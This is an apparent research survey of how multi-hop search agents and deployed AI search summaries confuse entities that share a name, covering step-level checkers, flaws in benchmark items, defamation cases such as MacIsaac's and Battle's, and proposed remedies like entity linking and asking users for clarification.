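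GraphRail leaves the verdict to fixed rules. In *Where Search Agents Go Off the Rails* (2026), Jeon, Yoo and Lee use a fine-tuned language model only to rewrite the question, the documents and the reasoning as triples, each with two entities and a relation. "Who directed *Crash*?" would become (*Crash*, directed by, ENT1), where ENT1 is a placeholder for the unknown director. GraphRail then makes three comparisons:

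- question and evidence, to see whether the documents contain what the question requires;
- question and reasoning, to see whether the reasoning addresses that requirement;
- evidence and reasoning, to see whether both give the same value for the unknown.

To match a triple q from the question with a candidate triple c, it computes

A(q, c) = min s_f(q, c)

where s_f is the similarity of field f, and the minimum runs over the fields that the question specifies. A perfect match on the film's title therefore cannot hide a poor match on the relation. GraphRail accepts a match if A is at least 0.60. It then assigns each requirement one of six states: conflict, unsupported, grounded, unused, open or missing. When auditing a finished run, it reports an error if any claim is in conflict or unsupported, or if the evidence for a requirement is missing at the end.

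*SAFE* (Kwon, Yoon and Hwang, 2026) uses a trained verifier to check each step before the answering model writes the next one. Every factual step must correspond to a single triple that the passages support. The verifier chooses from ten error types in four categories. Procedural errors include repetition and irrelevant steps. Attribution errors include claims that the passages contradict or do not contain. Logical errors are invalid inferences, and a final-answer error is a conclusion that does not follow from the steps. Another attribution error, "premature attribution", is using a fact about an entity before any step has linked that entity to the question. This error is especially relevant to bridge entities.

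SAFE's verifier is a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that returns an error type, a diagnosis and guidance for the next attempt. A larger model produced most of its training examples of bad reasoning by inserting errors into sound reasoning. Kwon and colleagues then added 848 cases based on mistakes that the first version handled badly, including confusion between entities with similar names. These cases raised average accuracy by 2.9 points.

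### Checkers that flag almost everything

To test StepGap, Ji and colleagues had people label 181 steps from 82 questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had answered. Of the steps StepGap flagged, 71.0% were faulty (its precision), and it flagged 73.1% of all faulty steps (its recall). These percentages imply that it correctly flagged 76 of about 104 faulty steps and wrongly flagged 31 of the 77 sound ones. It therefore approved 60% of sound steps and 27% of faulty ones, so its approval roughly doubles the odds that a step is sound.

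Ji and colleagues summarize this performance with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. StepGap scored 72.0, and the version with GPT-4.1-mini at every stage scored 70.1, a difference within the margin of error. But a high F1 is easy to get when most steps are faulty, and a checker that flagged all 181 steps would have scored about 73.

One checker used GPT-5-mini, the largest model in the comparison, for every stage and flagged 87.8% of the steps. It labeled every flagged step "irrelevant evidence" and never used the other two categories. In one case it rejected a true, well-supported statement that Damien Chazelle directed *Whiplash* because it could not find an exactly matching quote. A newer model might accept paraphrases more often.

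This checker nevertheless had the highest score on a question-level measure, which counts a success whenever a checker flags at least one step behind a wrong answer. It scored 91.4, compared with 81.2 for StepGap. If a share w of answers is wrong, flagging everything earns a score of

2w / (1 + w)

which is 0.91 when 84% of answers are wrong, as they were here. Ji and colleagues point out this trap themselves and recommend step-level measures for that reason.

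The same problem affects GraphRail's results. Jeon and colleagues audited 500 runs per benchmark from Search-R1, a model trained to alternate between reasoning and searching. On HotpotQA, human annotators found an error in 54.8% of the runs. The last column below is calculated from that rate and the published precision and recall.

| Checker | Precision (%) | Flawed runs flagged (%) | Sound runs flagged (%) |
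|---|---|---|---|
| GraphRail (4B extractor) | 58.1 | 96.0 | 84 |
| Self-RAG (7B) | 66.5 | 60.9 | 37 |
| IBM Granite (8B) | 73.9 | 63.1 | 27 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.8 | 56.2 | 14 |

GraphRail missed very few flawed runs, but it also flagged most of the sound ones. Jeon and colleagues rank the checkers by F₆, a version of F1 that gives recall much more weight, because a missed error can mislead every later step. On HotpotQA, GraphRail scored 94.3 and GPT-4.1-mini scored 56.7, but a checker that flagged every run would have scored about 98.

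GraphRail's approvals are still informative. It would have approved about 47 of the 500 HotpotQA runs, 36 of them sound. GPT-4.1-mini would have approved about 314, 194 of them sound. An approval from GraphRail therefore multiplies the odds that a run is sound by about four, compared with about two for GPT-4.1-mini. A designer who mainly fears false acceptances might prefer GraphRail, even though it rejects five out of six sound runs.

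### Right answers from flawed chains

StepGap flagged at least one step in 56 of the 69 questions that the model answered wrongly, and in 12 of the 13 it answered correctly. Ji and colleagues call the flagged correct answers "lucky-correct", because a model can reach the right answer from memory or by a shortcut even if the evidence doesn't support its reasoning.

That certainly happens, but 13 correct answers are too few to show how often. StepGap flagged 12 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from 64% to nearly 100%, so the data don't show that StepGap flags correct answers more often than wrong ones. Some of the flags are probably mistakes. StepGap wrongly flagged 40% of sound steps, and questions averaged 2.2 steps. If these mistakes were independent, a completely sound chain of average length would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one flag. In their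 review, Ji and colleagues treat the 12 as false positives and blame some on comparison questions, where the entailment model fails to combine facts from different steps. They had human labels for every step but don't report how many of the 12 chains contained a real gap.

Jeon and colleagues' annotations are better evidence because people judged the chains and there were 531 correct answers. About 35% of those answers had an error in the reasoning. The annotators started from labels that a language model had proposed, which may have influenced their judgments.

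| Finding (%) | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs: misattribution from a retrieved document | 14.8 | 38.4 | 33.8 |
| All runs: claim made up without evidence | 13.0 | 14.8 | 21.6 |
| Correct answers: any error in the chain | 19.6 | 55.1 | 43.7 |
| Correct answers: misattribution from a retrieved document | 4.3 | 29.9 | 9.1 |

Misattribution from a retrieved document means that the model drew its claim from a page that did not support it. This category would include facts taken from a rival's page, but it also includes other misreadings, and Jeon and colleagues don't count the two separately. Misattribution was more common than making up a claim without evidence on all three benchmarks, so a checker that looks only for invented facts would miss a large part of the problem.

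Advani (2026), in *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, found even more flawed reasoning in older models with seven or eight billion parameters. Across 10,734 reasoning traces in mathematics, science and multi-hop questions, between 50% and 69% of each model's correct answers had flawed reasoning. On HotpotQA the average was 67.9%. Language-model judges scored each step 0, 0.5 or 1, and Advani counted a trace as flawed if its average score was below 0.8.

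The measure can err in both directions. Under its published prompt, the judge checks whether a supplied context supports the step, so it could count a true statement that the model remembered as a flaw. But a five-step chain with one completely wrong step averages exactly 0.8 and passes. That step could be a wrong bridge entity, if the remaining steps accurately report facts about it.

### Feedback from the same model and from another

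Advani also tested whether simple interventions improved the reasoning. He measured their effects with Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one.

Asking a model to review its reasoning for flaws changed reasoning quality by −0.14 on average and −0.33 at worst. Telling it to verify each step before continuing changed quality by −0.15 on average. These two prompts reduced quality in 78% of the conditions tested. Supplying retrieved evidence had an average effect of +0.41. The effect was between +0.51 and +0.93 on HotpotQA, but almost zero on the science questions.

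The retrieval result is a best case, as Advani acknowledges. For HotpotQA, the models received the benchmark's supporting sentences, and for mathematics, they received the benchmark's breakdown of the solution, so they never had to choose between pages about two people with the same name. The result agrees with earlier research on self-correction, but an ordinary retriever would help less.

Advani suspects that larger models might be better at reviewing their own reasoning. Kwon and colleagues have so far found little sign of this. They compared SAFE with unchecked reasoning and with self-verification, in which the answering model checks its own steps. A language model judged whether the final answers were correct.

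| Answering model | No check (%) | Self-verification (%) | SAFE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five models with 4 to 14 billion parameters | 76.7 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 85.0 | 82.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 86.7 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

Self-verification lowered accuracy for four of the five smaller models. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, appeared to improve from 66.6% to 74.3%, but when a different judge scored the answers, self-verification lowered its accuracy from 63.8% to 56.2%. The tests of Gemini and GPT-5.4 mini used only 300 questions each, so losses of two or three points could be due to chance.

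In one example, SAFE's verifier caught an error that the answering model's self-check approved. The question was whether Missisa Lake and Lake Eden are in the same country. One passage described Eden, a community in New York, and another described Lake Eden in Alberta. The model placed Lake Eden in New York. The verifier flagged that the second passage contradicted this and instructed the model to use Alberta. It could correct this entity-binding error from the passages alone.

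The content of the verifier's feedback also affected accuracy. With Gemma 3 12B as the answering model, accuracy was 81.9% when the feedback contained only an explanation of the error, 85.5% when it contained only guidance for the next attempt, and 86.2% when it contained both.

In the main tests, the ten passages always included the gold passages. Kwon and colleagues also removed one gold passage per question and trained a verifier to detect missing evidence and write a search query. Average accuracy was 44.9% without a new search and 85.8% with one. The verifier can evidently detect many gaps, although this test has the same limit as the earlier tests that deleted evidence.

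A checker with many false alarms can still improve a system if the main effect of a false alarm is another search. GraphRail's feedback raised Search-R1's exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA from 38.8% to 46.4%, but it lowered the results of ReAct, an older method that alternates written reasoning with search commands, on two of the three benchmarks. Using StepGap as a source of training rewards also had mixed results, raising a Qwen model's average exact match from 32.1% to 35.4% but lowering a Llama model's from 28.1% to 25.4%.

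### What faulty benchmark items do to the count

In these experiments, an answer mostly counts as wrong when it doesn't match a gold answer, but some gold answers are wrong or unsupported. Before training SAFE, Kwon and colleagues had a language model extract triples from each question's gold passages and look for a chain connecting the question to the gold answer. In the validation sets, it found no chain for 3.1% of HotpotQA questions, 7.2% of 2WikiMultihopQA questions and 14.2% of MuSiQue questions. They removed these items from training and testing. Putting 5,300 such items back into the training data lowered average accuracy from 85.6% to 83.0%.

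One of the removed questions asked where the creator of the *Allegory of Isabella d'Este's Coronation* died. The painter was Lorenzo Costa the Elder, but the benchmark's second passage is about his grandson, Lorenzo Costa the Younger, who worked in Mantua. The gold answer, Mantua, is still correct, because the elder Costa died there. In another case, the gold answer gives a director's nationality as Lebanese, while the gold passage describes her as Palestinian.

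The 14% figure is only an estimate of how many MuSiQue items are faulty. Kwon and colleagues show three valid questions that their method removed, including one that compares the ages of two directors whose birth years are in the passages. *ConRAG* (2026) separately found at least one unsupported link in 312 of 2,066 MuSiQue questions, or 15%. But it found such links in 95 of 6,785 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, or 1.4%, far below Kwon and colleagues' figure.

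A question can also have a valid answer that the benchmark does not list. *A²Search* (2025) estimated that 19.7% of questions in MuSiQue, 11.1% in HotpotQA and 8.6% in 2WikiMultihopQA have such answers. The paper calls this estimate coarse because it relied on automatic labels. If a benchmark listed only Toronto as the gold answer to the question about *Crash*, "London, Ontario" would count as wrong even though it fits equally well.

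Questions with wrong gold answers distort the results more as systems improve. Suppose the gold answer is wrong for 50 of 1,000 questions, and a system is right 60% of the time whether or not the gold answer is correct. The benchmark would count 430 answers as wrong, but 30 of those (7%) would be right. If the system were right 90% of the time, the benchmark would count 145 answers as wrong, and 45 of those (31%) would be right. An inspector that passes 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones would then pass about 100 of those 145 answers. All of these would be counted as false acceptances, but about 40 would be correct approvals.

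A system can also get credit for a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake as the benchmark. And if the gold answer is right but its evidence is missing, a checker that reports the gap may appear to have raised a false alarm. This could explain some of StepGap's flags on correct answers.

Removing faulty items makes the scores easier to interpret, but it also removes some of the ambiguous questions on which grounded wrong answers are most likely. SAFE's 85.6% therefore applies to questions whose evidence leads to the gold answer. *REALHOP* (2026) instead built questions whose answers are newly coined names, then added sentences about competing relations that do not give the answer. Human reviewers accepted 98 of 100 sampled questions. A test like this can include distractors and still have a clear gold answer.

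### Whether the check returns to the original question

A wrong bridge entity may fit the previous step perfectly, so a checker may miss the error if it doesn't also compare the entity with the original question. StepGap, GraphRail and SAFE all make this comparison to some extent, but the published judge prompt in Advani's study does not.

| Check | Compared with the original question | What earlier steps contribute |
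|---|---|---|
| StepGap | Whether the step pursues the right entity and relation | Evidence that can support a final answer |
| GraphRail | Every requirement, against both documents and reasoning | Values that fill the placeholders |
| SAFE | Whether an intermediate step is relevant and linked to the question's subject | The basis for logical steps and the final answer |
| Advani's judge | Nothing | Nothing, since it receives only the context and one step |

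In StepGap, only Stage A is designed to compare the step with the question. It prompts GPT-4.1-mini to accept a search step if the entity appears verbatim in the question or is "the correct intermediate result". *Crash* passes because the title is in the question. The model has no gold answer for checking whether Haggis is the correct intermediate result. For final answers, one example in the prompt accepts a person's name because the question is a "who" question. Ji and colleagues report that the checker performs worse without Stage A, but the precision, recall and F1 they give for that test are identical to those for a different checker, which looks like a copying error.

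GraphRail checks the question most systematically because it compares each of the question's requirements with the evidence. But once it finds a value for a placeholder, it treats that value as known. If a document says that Paul Haggis directed *Crash*, the next requirement becomes (Paul Haggis, born in, ENT2), and his biography satisfies it. If the question specifies the 1996 film, GraphRail could catch the mismatch with Haggis's 2004 film only if its similarity model scores "1996" and "2004" below 0.60.

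SAFE's check for premature attribution would require a step establishing that Haggis directed *Crash* before any step about his birthplace. The first document supports that step, so the verifier should accept it. Following its prompt, the verifier then compares the final answer with the conclusion of the preceding steps, and "London, Ontario" passes. SAFE is more likely to catch the error with the two John Knoxes if the passages describe both men, since the verifier has the question and was trained on entities with similar names. It would have to do so at the step that gives the death year, because the final check would only confirm that the answer matches that step.

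Working backwards from the finished answer is a more direct way to return to the question. *SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes an audit that splits the question into its separate conditions and checks for any that the evidence never confirmed. It then traces each unconfirmed condition to the earliest decision that assumed it was met. If the question specified the film of Ballard's *Crash*, such an audit could reveal that no evidence linked Haggis's film to Ballard.

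Liang and colleagues tested this audit together with two others on 1,243 failed runs by search agents. Using GPT-5.5, the complete system identified the exact step that caused the failure in 44.9% of runs, and a step within the range annotators considered acceptable in 58.7%. The best simpler method reached 39.0% and 51.9%. The task was easier than an inspector's in one respect, because the auditor was told that the answer was wrong. They also kept only runs in which annotators could identify the error from the record. A run that ended with a well-supported answer about the wrong *Crash*, with no sign that another film existed, would not have qualified.

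## Wrong but sourced answers in deployed AI search products

Search companies now put written answers above or beside their lists of links. Google's version, the AI Overview, draws on web pages and links to some of them. Several people have found that a summary about them included another person's history. A few of these cases are documented well enough to compare with the laboratory errors.

### Two people given a namesake's convictions

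In December 2025, the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac because of an AI Overview about him. According to MacIsaac, the overview falsely described him as convicted of sexual assault and internet luring and listed on the national sex offender registry. The Canadian Press reported in *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) that he later learned the material came from online articles about a man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. That man was from Newfoundland, according to Godin's *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation*.

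The First Nation apologized publicly. Google amended the results, according to Gizmodo's *Prominent Canadian Musician Says Gig Was Cancelled*, which cites the Globe and Mail. A Google spokesperson said the company learns from cases in which its features "misinterpret web content or miss some context". MacIsaac said in December that Google had apologized, but in the lawsuit he filed in February 2026 he said it had not. rdnewsNOW's *Alleged defamation* (2026) reports that he sought $1.5 million and had feared for his safety on stage. Powless (2026) reports in *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* that he ended the suit on July 29. The court therefore never ruled on what had gone wrong.

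The explanation about the other man comes mainly from MacIsaac, and Google neither confirmed nor denied it in its statement. If he is right, the two men probably had different first names, and an inspector that compared full names could have rejected the summary. A looser check might have accepted it, since an article about the other man would seem to support a short claim such as "MacIsaac has a conviction for sexual assault".

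An American case from 2023 left a clearer record because the complaint quotes the summary. *Libel by Chatbot?* (Browning, 2026) reproduces the text that Microsoft's Bing allegedly displayed for the name "Jeffery Battle". It described him as the Aerospace Professor, a US Air Force veteran who teaches at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University. It then said, "However, Battle was sentenced to eighteen years in prison", for seditious conspiracy and levying war against the United States. The person sentenced was a different man, Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had tried to join the Taliban, and the summary linked to that man's Wikipedia page.

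Browning calls this "libel by juxtaposition", because each statement is true of one of the men and the falsehood comes from combining them. Llama-2 made the same mistake when it merged two men named Dick Hanley in Chiang and Lee's experiment. In Bing's text, the word "However" makes both halves read as if they are about one person. A support check that splits the text into short claims would probably discard that word and then find a source for every claim. A better check could have caught this error too, using the different spelling of the first name and the extra middle name.

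Battle had reported the problem to Microsoft several times. The text sometimes disappeared but came back under other web addresses. He sued for $25 million, alleging that he had stopped marketing his new autobiography, that he risked wrongful detention and that his family needed to move. In *Battle v. Microsoft Corporation* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland sent the dispute to arbitration under the terms of Battle's Microsoft account, without deciding whether the summary had defamed him.

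### Clues on the source page and in the question

When users asked Google in 2024 which US presidents had attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the AI Overview answered that Andrew Jackson had graduated in 2005 and William Harrison in both 1953 and 1974. Fortune (2024) traced the dates to a university page about alumni who share names with presidents. The overview left out the page's explanation that only the names were shared.

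An inspector could have caught this error by reading the whole page. If it had received only the list of names and years, it would have found explicit support for "Andrew Jackson graduated in 2005". It could also have caught the error by knowing that President Jackson died in 1845, but a rule like PRISMA's would forbid it to use outside knowledge.

In 2025, the humor columnist Dave Barry searched for himself on Google and clicked on a suggested question, "What happened to Dave Barry?" As TidBITS's *What Happened to Dave Barry?* recounts, the first answer was that he had died of cancer, and later answers showed that Google was confusing him with a Dave Barry from Dorchester, Massachusetts. The first answer combined the columnist's photograph and Pulitzer Prize with the false report of his death, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

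Barry told Google that he was alive. The next version of the answer dropped accurate information about his career but kept the claim that he had died. A later version replaced his achievements with details about the Dorchester man, a political activist who had died. This may have made the answer more consistent, since more of it was about one person, but it was even less useful to someone asking about the columnist. The question fits both men, and arguably fits the activist better. An inspector could have flagged the mixture of the two men in the first answer, but could not have determined from the question alone which Dave Barry a user meant.

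### Confusions that the sources do not support

Some answers that confuse one entity with another are also unsupported by their sources. In January 2026, AI Overviews linked two Munich publishing companies to scams. LG München I (2026), the judgment of a regional court in Munich, lists the false statements, including claims that the publishers lured customers into unwanted subscriptions and ignored written inquiries. The court found that Google's system had confused the publishers with other firms, but also that the claims "are not even made in the search results", as So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*. Other overviews for similar searches warned readers not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company, so the system sometimes distinguished them correctly.

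On May 28 the court granted an interim injunction and held Google directly liable for the statements. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers this theory of liability more unusual than the falsehood itself. Google called the errors specific and narrow and said it would appeal.

According to PPC Land, the judges also thought Google could have compared the overview with its sources without contacting anyone, and that it failed to do so even after the publishers complained. Such a comparison should have exposed the unsupported claims about the publishers. It would be less reliable in the Battle case, where every statement has a source and the checker must also notice that the sources are about two different people.

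Other lawsuits involve the same kind of error as the Munich case. Browning describes a complaint by Wolf River Electric, a solar company. Google's AI named it as a defendant in a real case that Minnesota's attorney general had brought against other solar companies. In June 2026, *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, counted nine American lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output. In the two newest, summaries by Google's and X's systems allegedly turned accusations of fraud into a court's finding of fraud. The post contrasts these with Battle's case, its example of merging documents about people with similar names.

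### What an error reveals about the checks

Companies seldom disclose which checks an answer went through. The wrong summary about MacIsaac could have come from a system with no inspector, from one whose inspector approved the summary, or from one that displayed it despite its inspector's objection. S2G-RAG did the last of these in experiments, answering after its judge had repeatedly found the evidence insufficient. The Munich court's criticism doesn't show which automatic checks ran before the complaints, because it concerns what Google failed to do after them.

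A search for a person's name may also take only one step, so these cases are not direct evidence about inspectors in multi-hop systems. They do show that grounded answers that confuse people with the same name reach the public and cause harm.

They also provide no error rate, because nobody knows how many summaries about people with shared names were correct. Wrong summaries attract attention mainly when they are damaging or absurd. MacIsaac learned of the one about him only because the concert's organizers confronted him with it. If a summary gives the birthplace of the wrong film director, the user may never notice, and the director has little reason to sue.

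### Audits of legal research tools and news assistants

Audits can measure error rates because they score correct answers as well as wrong ones. Most were not designed to count answers that are supported by their sources but wrong, though their figures can sometimes set an upper limit on how common such answers are.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2024) tested three commercial legal research tools: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The study was preregistered, used more than 200 questions, and scored the answers by hand. All three tools used retrieval, and LexisNexis had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4 without retrieval.

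The Stanford team counted an answer as a hallucination if it was factually wrong or if it cited a source that did not support it. The 17–33% hallucination rates therefore include both wrong content and bad sourcing, so the share of answers that were supported but wrong can be no higher than these rates. The products tested were from 2024, so the results are a poor guide to the error rates of current tools.

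A larger study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2025) and the BBC followed in October 2025. Professional journalists scored more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context and the separation of opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major inaccuracies in 20%.

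The last two groups add up to 51%, but only 45% of answers had any significant problem, so at least 6% must have been in both groups. At most 14% of answers were therefore seriously inaccurate without a serious sourcing problem. This is the closest the study comes to a figure for answers that were sourced but wrong, and it is still a loose upper limit because it could include outdated facts and invented details. Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. According to the EBU and BBC, 72% of its answers had a significant sourcing issue, compared with less than 25% for each of the other assistants.

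The assistants had already improved. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that 51% of answers to questions about BBC news had significant problems in a BBC study from February 2025, compared with 37% in the later study.

### An audit of AI Overviews in 2026

Oumi, an AI company, tested Google's AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026. It used 4,326 searches based on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, according to Search Engine Land. Oumi scored each answer for accuracy and separately checked whether the linked pages fully supported it. Between the two tests, Google replaced the underlying model, Gemini 2, with Gemini 3.

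Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers without full support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Multiplying these rates gives the breakdown below, as shares of all answers.

| Type of answer | October 2025, Gemini 2 (%) | February 2026, Gemini 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right and fully supported | 54 | 40 |
| Right but not fully supported | 31 | 51 |
| Wrong, with or without support | 15 | 9 |

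The change mostly concerns right answers that the linked pages don't fully support, not grounded wrong answers. In February, an inspector that required full support from those pages would have rejected more than half of the right answers. *MuninAI* found an even greater mismatch between correctness and support in research assistants.

The table also puts an upper limit on the share of supported answers that were wrong. Even if the linked pages had fully supported every wrong answer in February, wrong answers would have made up 9 of every 49 supported answers, or about 18%. The true share must be lower, because TechSpot reports that a page with the correct information sometimes appeared directly below a wrong overview. For comparison, between 6% and 11% of fully grounded answers were not correct in the four conversational-memory systems discussed earlier.

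Oumi scored the answers with AI tools, which make mistakes themselves. Google can also produce different overviews for the same search seconds apart. A Google spokesperson called the test flawed because its questions do not resemble what people search for. The Star's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026) reports that in Google's own tests, Gemini 3 gave incorrect information 28% of the time when it worked alone. Google said that overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results.

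Users get little warning when an answer is wrong. In July 2026, the nonprofit Common Sense found that Google's AI search features gave correct and incorrect answers with similar confidence, according to Axios' *Google's AI search fails child-safety tests* (2026).

The choice of questions matters even more for errors about namesakes. SimpleQA's questions are meant to have a single, indisputable answer, so "Who directed *Crash*?" would not qualify. A test like this can catch a system that ignores an identifying detail, but it largely leaves out questions that fit two people equally well. Oumi's 9% could therefore underestimate how often overviews are wrong when someone searches for only a shared name.

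## Tests of remedies for entity errors

Designers can try to prevent entity errors by carrying the user's full description through every step, searching for rival entities, linking names to unique identifiers, asking the user for clarification, or having a different model check the answer. Few trials have tested these remedies on rival entities, so much of the evidence comes from related tasks.

The question about where the director of *Crash* was born illustrates what each remedy could do. Suppose the asker means Cronenberg's film and the system answers "London, Ontario". In the first version, the question specifies the 1996 film, but the subquestion drops the year. In the second, the question specifies the film adaptation of Ballard's novel *Crash*, but the retriever finds only pages about Haggis's film. In the third, the question gives only the title.

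| Remedy | Subquestion drops the year | No pages about Cronenberg's film | Title only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the full description | Succeeds, because the year rules out the 2004 film | Exposes the unconfirmed link to Ballard, but a new search must find Cronenberg | Stops, because there is nothing more to carry |
| Search for rivals | Succeeds if the check then uses the year | Succeeds if the search finds Cronenberg's film | Finds both films but can't choose |
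| Link to identifiers | Succeeds if the linker receives the year | Succeeds if the knowledge base records the source novel | Picks one film, possibly the wrong one |
| Ask, or list both answers | Succeeds, but the question already had the answer | Succeeds if something prompts the system to ask | Succeeds |
| Use a different checker | May notice the missing year | Stops, unless the model may use its own knowledge of Ballard | Stops |

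### Carrying the full description

With this remedy, the second subquestion becomes "Where was the director of the 1996 film *Crash* born?" instead of "Where was Paul Haggis born?" PRISMA's repair in the John Knox case similarly used a new search query that described Knox as the author of the book. Longer subquestions can make retrieval harder, because a biography may not mention the film's year. Kumar also found that short subquestions matched their supporting paragraphs much better than whole questions did. A system could therefore search with the short subquestion and check the answer against the longer one.

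The final answer also needs a check against the original question. *Inter-Passage Verification for Multi-evidence Multi-answer QA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents RI²VER, a system that does this for questions with many right answers, such as who worked at both the Curtis Institute of Music and the Juilliard School. It retrieves 1,000 passages, and a model reads the top 200 one at a time and lists every possible answer. One passage places Renée Longy at Juilliard, so she becomes a candidate.

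RI²VER then turns the original question into yes/no questions with a blank for the candidate. For Renée Longy, the questions are whether this is a person's name, whether she was employed at the Curtis Institute, and whether she was employed at Juilliard. For each question of fact, the system fetches one more passage from the 1,000, and a model answers "True" or "False". The system keeps the candidate only if every answer is "True".

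On QAMPARI, a benchmark of such questions, this check raised the precision of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model from 10.2% to 31.4%. Recall fell from 69.5% to 60.2%, and the time per question rose from 6.8 to 32.9 seconds. Checking each candidate against the whole question at once, instead of splitting the question, lowered F1 by 1.2 points on simple questions and by 6.5 to 8.4 points on questions that combined facts.

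Splitting can also fail when two people share a name. If one John Knox had taught at Curtis and another at Juilliard, both questions would get the answer "True" and the name would pass the check. For questions with a bridge entity, an example in the published prompt avoids this by keeping the link in a single question: "Is there a movie that is directed by" the candidate and written by Christina Hodson? A similar check for *Crash* would ask whether the director of the 1996 film was born in London, Ontario. A passage about Cronenberg would refute that if it were among the 1,000 passages.

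Chen and colleagues did not test RI²VER on rival entities, and they set aside ambiguous questions. Some errors that its checks missed look like confused names. RI²VER listed *The Duchess and the Dirtwater Fox* as a film that Mel Brooks wrote and directed, although Melvin Frank directed it. It also credited Paul Heller with a film based on a passage about the producer Robert W. Paul. A stronger verifier might have caught both errors.

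The fall in recall shows that the check needlessly rejected some right answers. Of 100 right answers it removed on QAMPARI, 83 lacked enough evidence in the passages and only 12 were removed because the verifier made a mistake. Fetching more evidence did not solve this. F1 was highest with one extra passage per question and declined as the number rose to five, perhaps because irrelevant passages distracted the model.

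### Searching for rival entities

A system can also look for other entities with the same name before anything seems wrong. After finding Haggis's film, it would search for other films called *Crash* and accept the answer only if the evidence ruled them out. This requires at least one extra search for every name.

An ordinary second search may return more pages about the entity the system already has. In *RVR* (retrieve-verify-retrieve), Qian, Chen and Choi (2026) trained a retriever to look for what the first search missed. A first retriever returns 100 documents, and a language model marks each as relevant or irrelevant. The system adds the top three or six relevant documents to the question, and a second retriever searches with this longer query. In training, the second retriever received some of the gold documents and had to find one of the others.

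The test was again QAMPARI. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the final 100 documents contained every answer, or at least 100 answers for questions with more than 100.

| Retriever | One search | Two rounds, language-model verifier | Two rounds, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 28.6 | 31.6 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 26.9 | 31.4 | 33.6 |
| INF-Retriever | 29.3 | 33.7 | 36.3 |

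The special training helped. With Contriever, the second round found 0.73 new answers per question, compared with 0.33 when the first retriever searched again. Two rounds took 5 to 9 seconds per question, compared with 1 to 4 for one search.

The verifier was the weaker part. Only 34% of the documents it approved contained a right answer, compared with 21% of all the documents it judged. Gains stopped after the second round, whereas with a perfect verifier the system kept finding new answers for five rounds. Qian and colleagues suggest that the language model kept approving documents that repeated known answers.

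RVR has not been tested on rival entities either. Each QAMPARI question has several answers, such as all the films by one director, whereas "Who directed *Crash*?" could be either of two questions with the same wording, one for each film of that name. But searching for a rival entity also requires finding pages that fit the query and differ from those already found. Given only "Who directed *Crash*?", RVR's verifier should approve pages about either film, so a second round could reveal the ambiguity.

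This remedy requires the system to find the rival entity and then rule it out. The closest test of the second step is Zhang and Sun's entity check, which reduced false acceptances but still accepted many entities with nearly identical names.

### Linking names to identifiers

The knowledge base Wikidata gives every person and film it covers a unique code, so the two films called *Crash* have different codes. A program called an entity linker lists the entries a name in a text might refer to and uses the context to pick one. If the system attaches the right codes to its facts, it can distinguish the reformer's death year from the bookseller's even though both men are named John Knox. Codes could also stop PRISMA's cache from reusing an answer about the 2004 film for a subquestion about the 1996 film.

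The linker still has to pick the right entry, so the original problem remains. In the AmbER tests, retrievers that used entity linking confused less popular people with their namesakes about as often as a retriever that compared meanings. Linkers that use current language models may well do better, but no linker can determine the right film from the title alone.

A code can hide uncertainty about which film is meant, because later steps would receive one film with no sign that the match was a guess. It would be safer to keep every entry that fits until evidence excludes it. Looking up a code should add little delay, but many people have no entry, possibly including the man whose convictions Google apparently attributed to Ashley MacIsaac.

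### Asking the user or listing every answer

Asking brings in the one fact that no document contains, which is what the asker meant. The cost depends on how often a guess would have been right. If 70 of 100 people mean Haggis's film and the system asks everyone, it interrupts 100 people to correct 30 answers, or 3.3 interruptions per corrected answer. If 95 mean Haggis's film, it takes 20. In general the figure is

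1 / (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the best guess is right. This assumes that people answer the question helpfully.

*InteractComp* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether search agents ask for clarification when they should. For each of 210 questions, annotators paired a little-known entity with a similar but popular one and described only what the two had in common. The agent could search, answer, or question a simulated user, who knew the distinguishing details but replied only "yes", "no" or "I don't know".

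The best of 17 models, GPT-5, was right 13.7% of the time. When the prompt included the distinguishing details, the best score was 71.5%, so missing information caused most of the failures. Allowing 20 rounds instead of five raised accuracy only from 14% to 20%, because the models asked hardly any more questions. Forcing the models to ask questions before answering raised accuracy from 14% to 40%.

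These results probably overstate how much asking would help in ordinary use. The right answer was always the little-known entity, so an agent that guessed the popular one was always wrong. Deng and colleagues also revised any question that at least two of three test models could answer without asking. Many real users mean the popular entity, and for them that guess would be correct.

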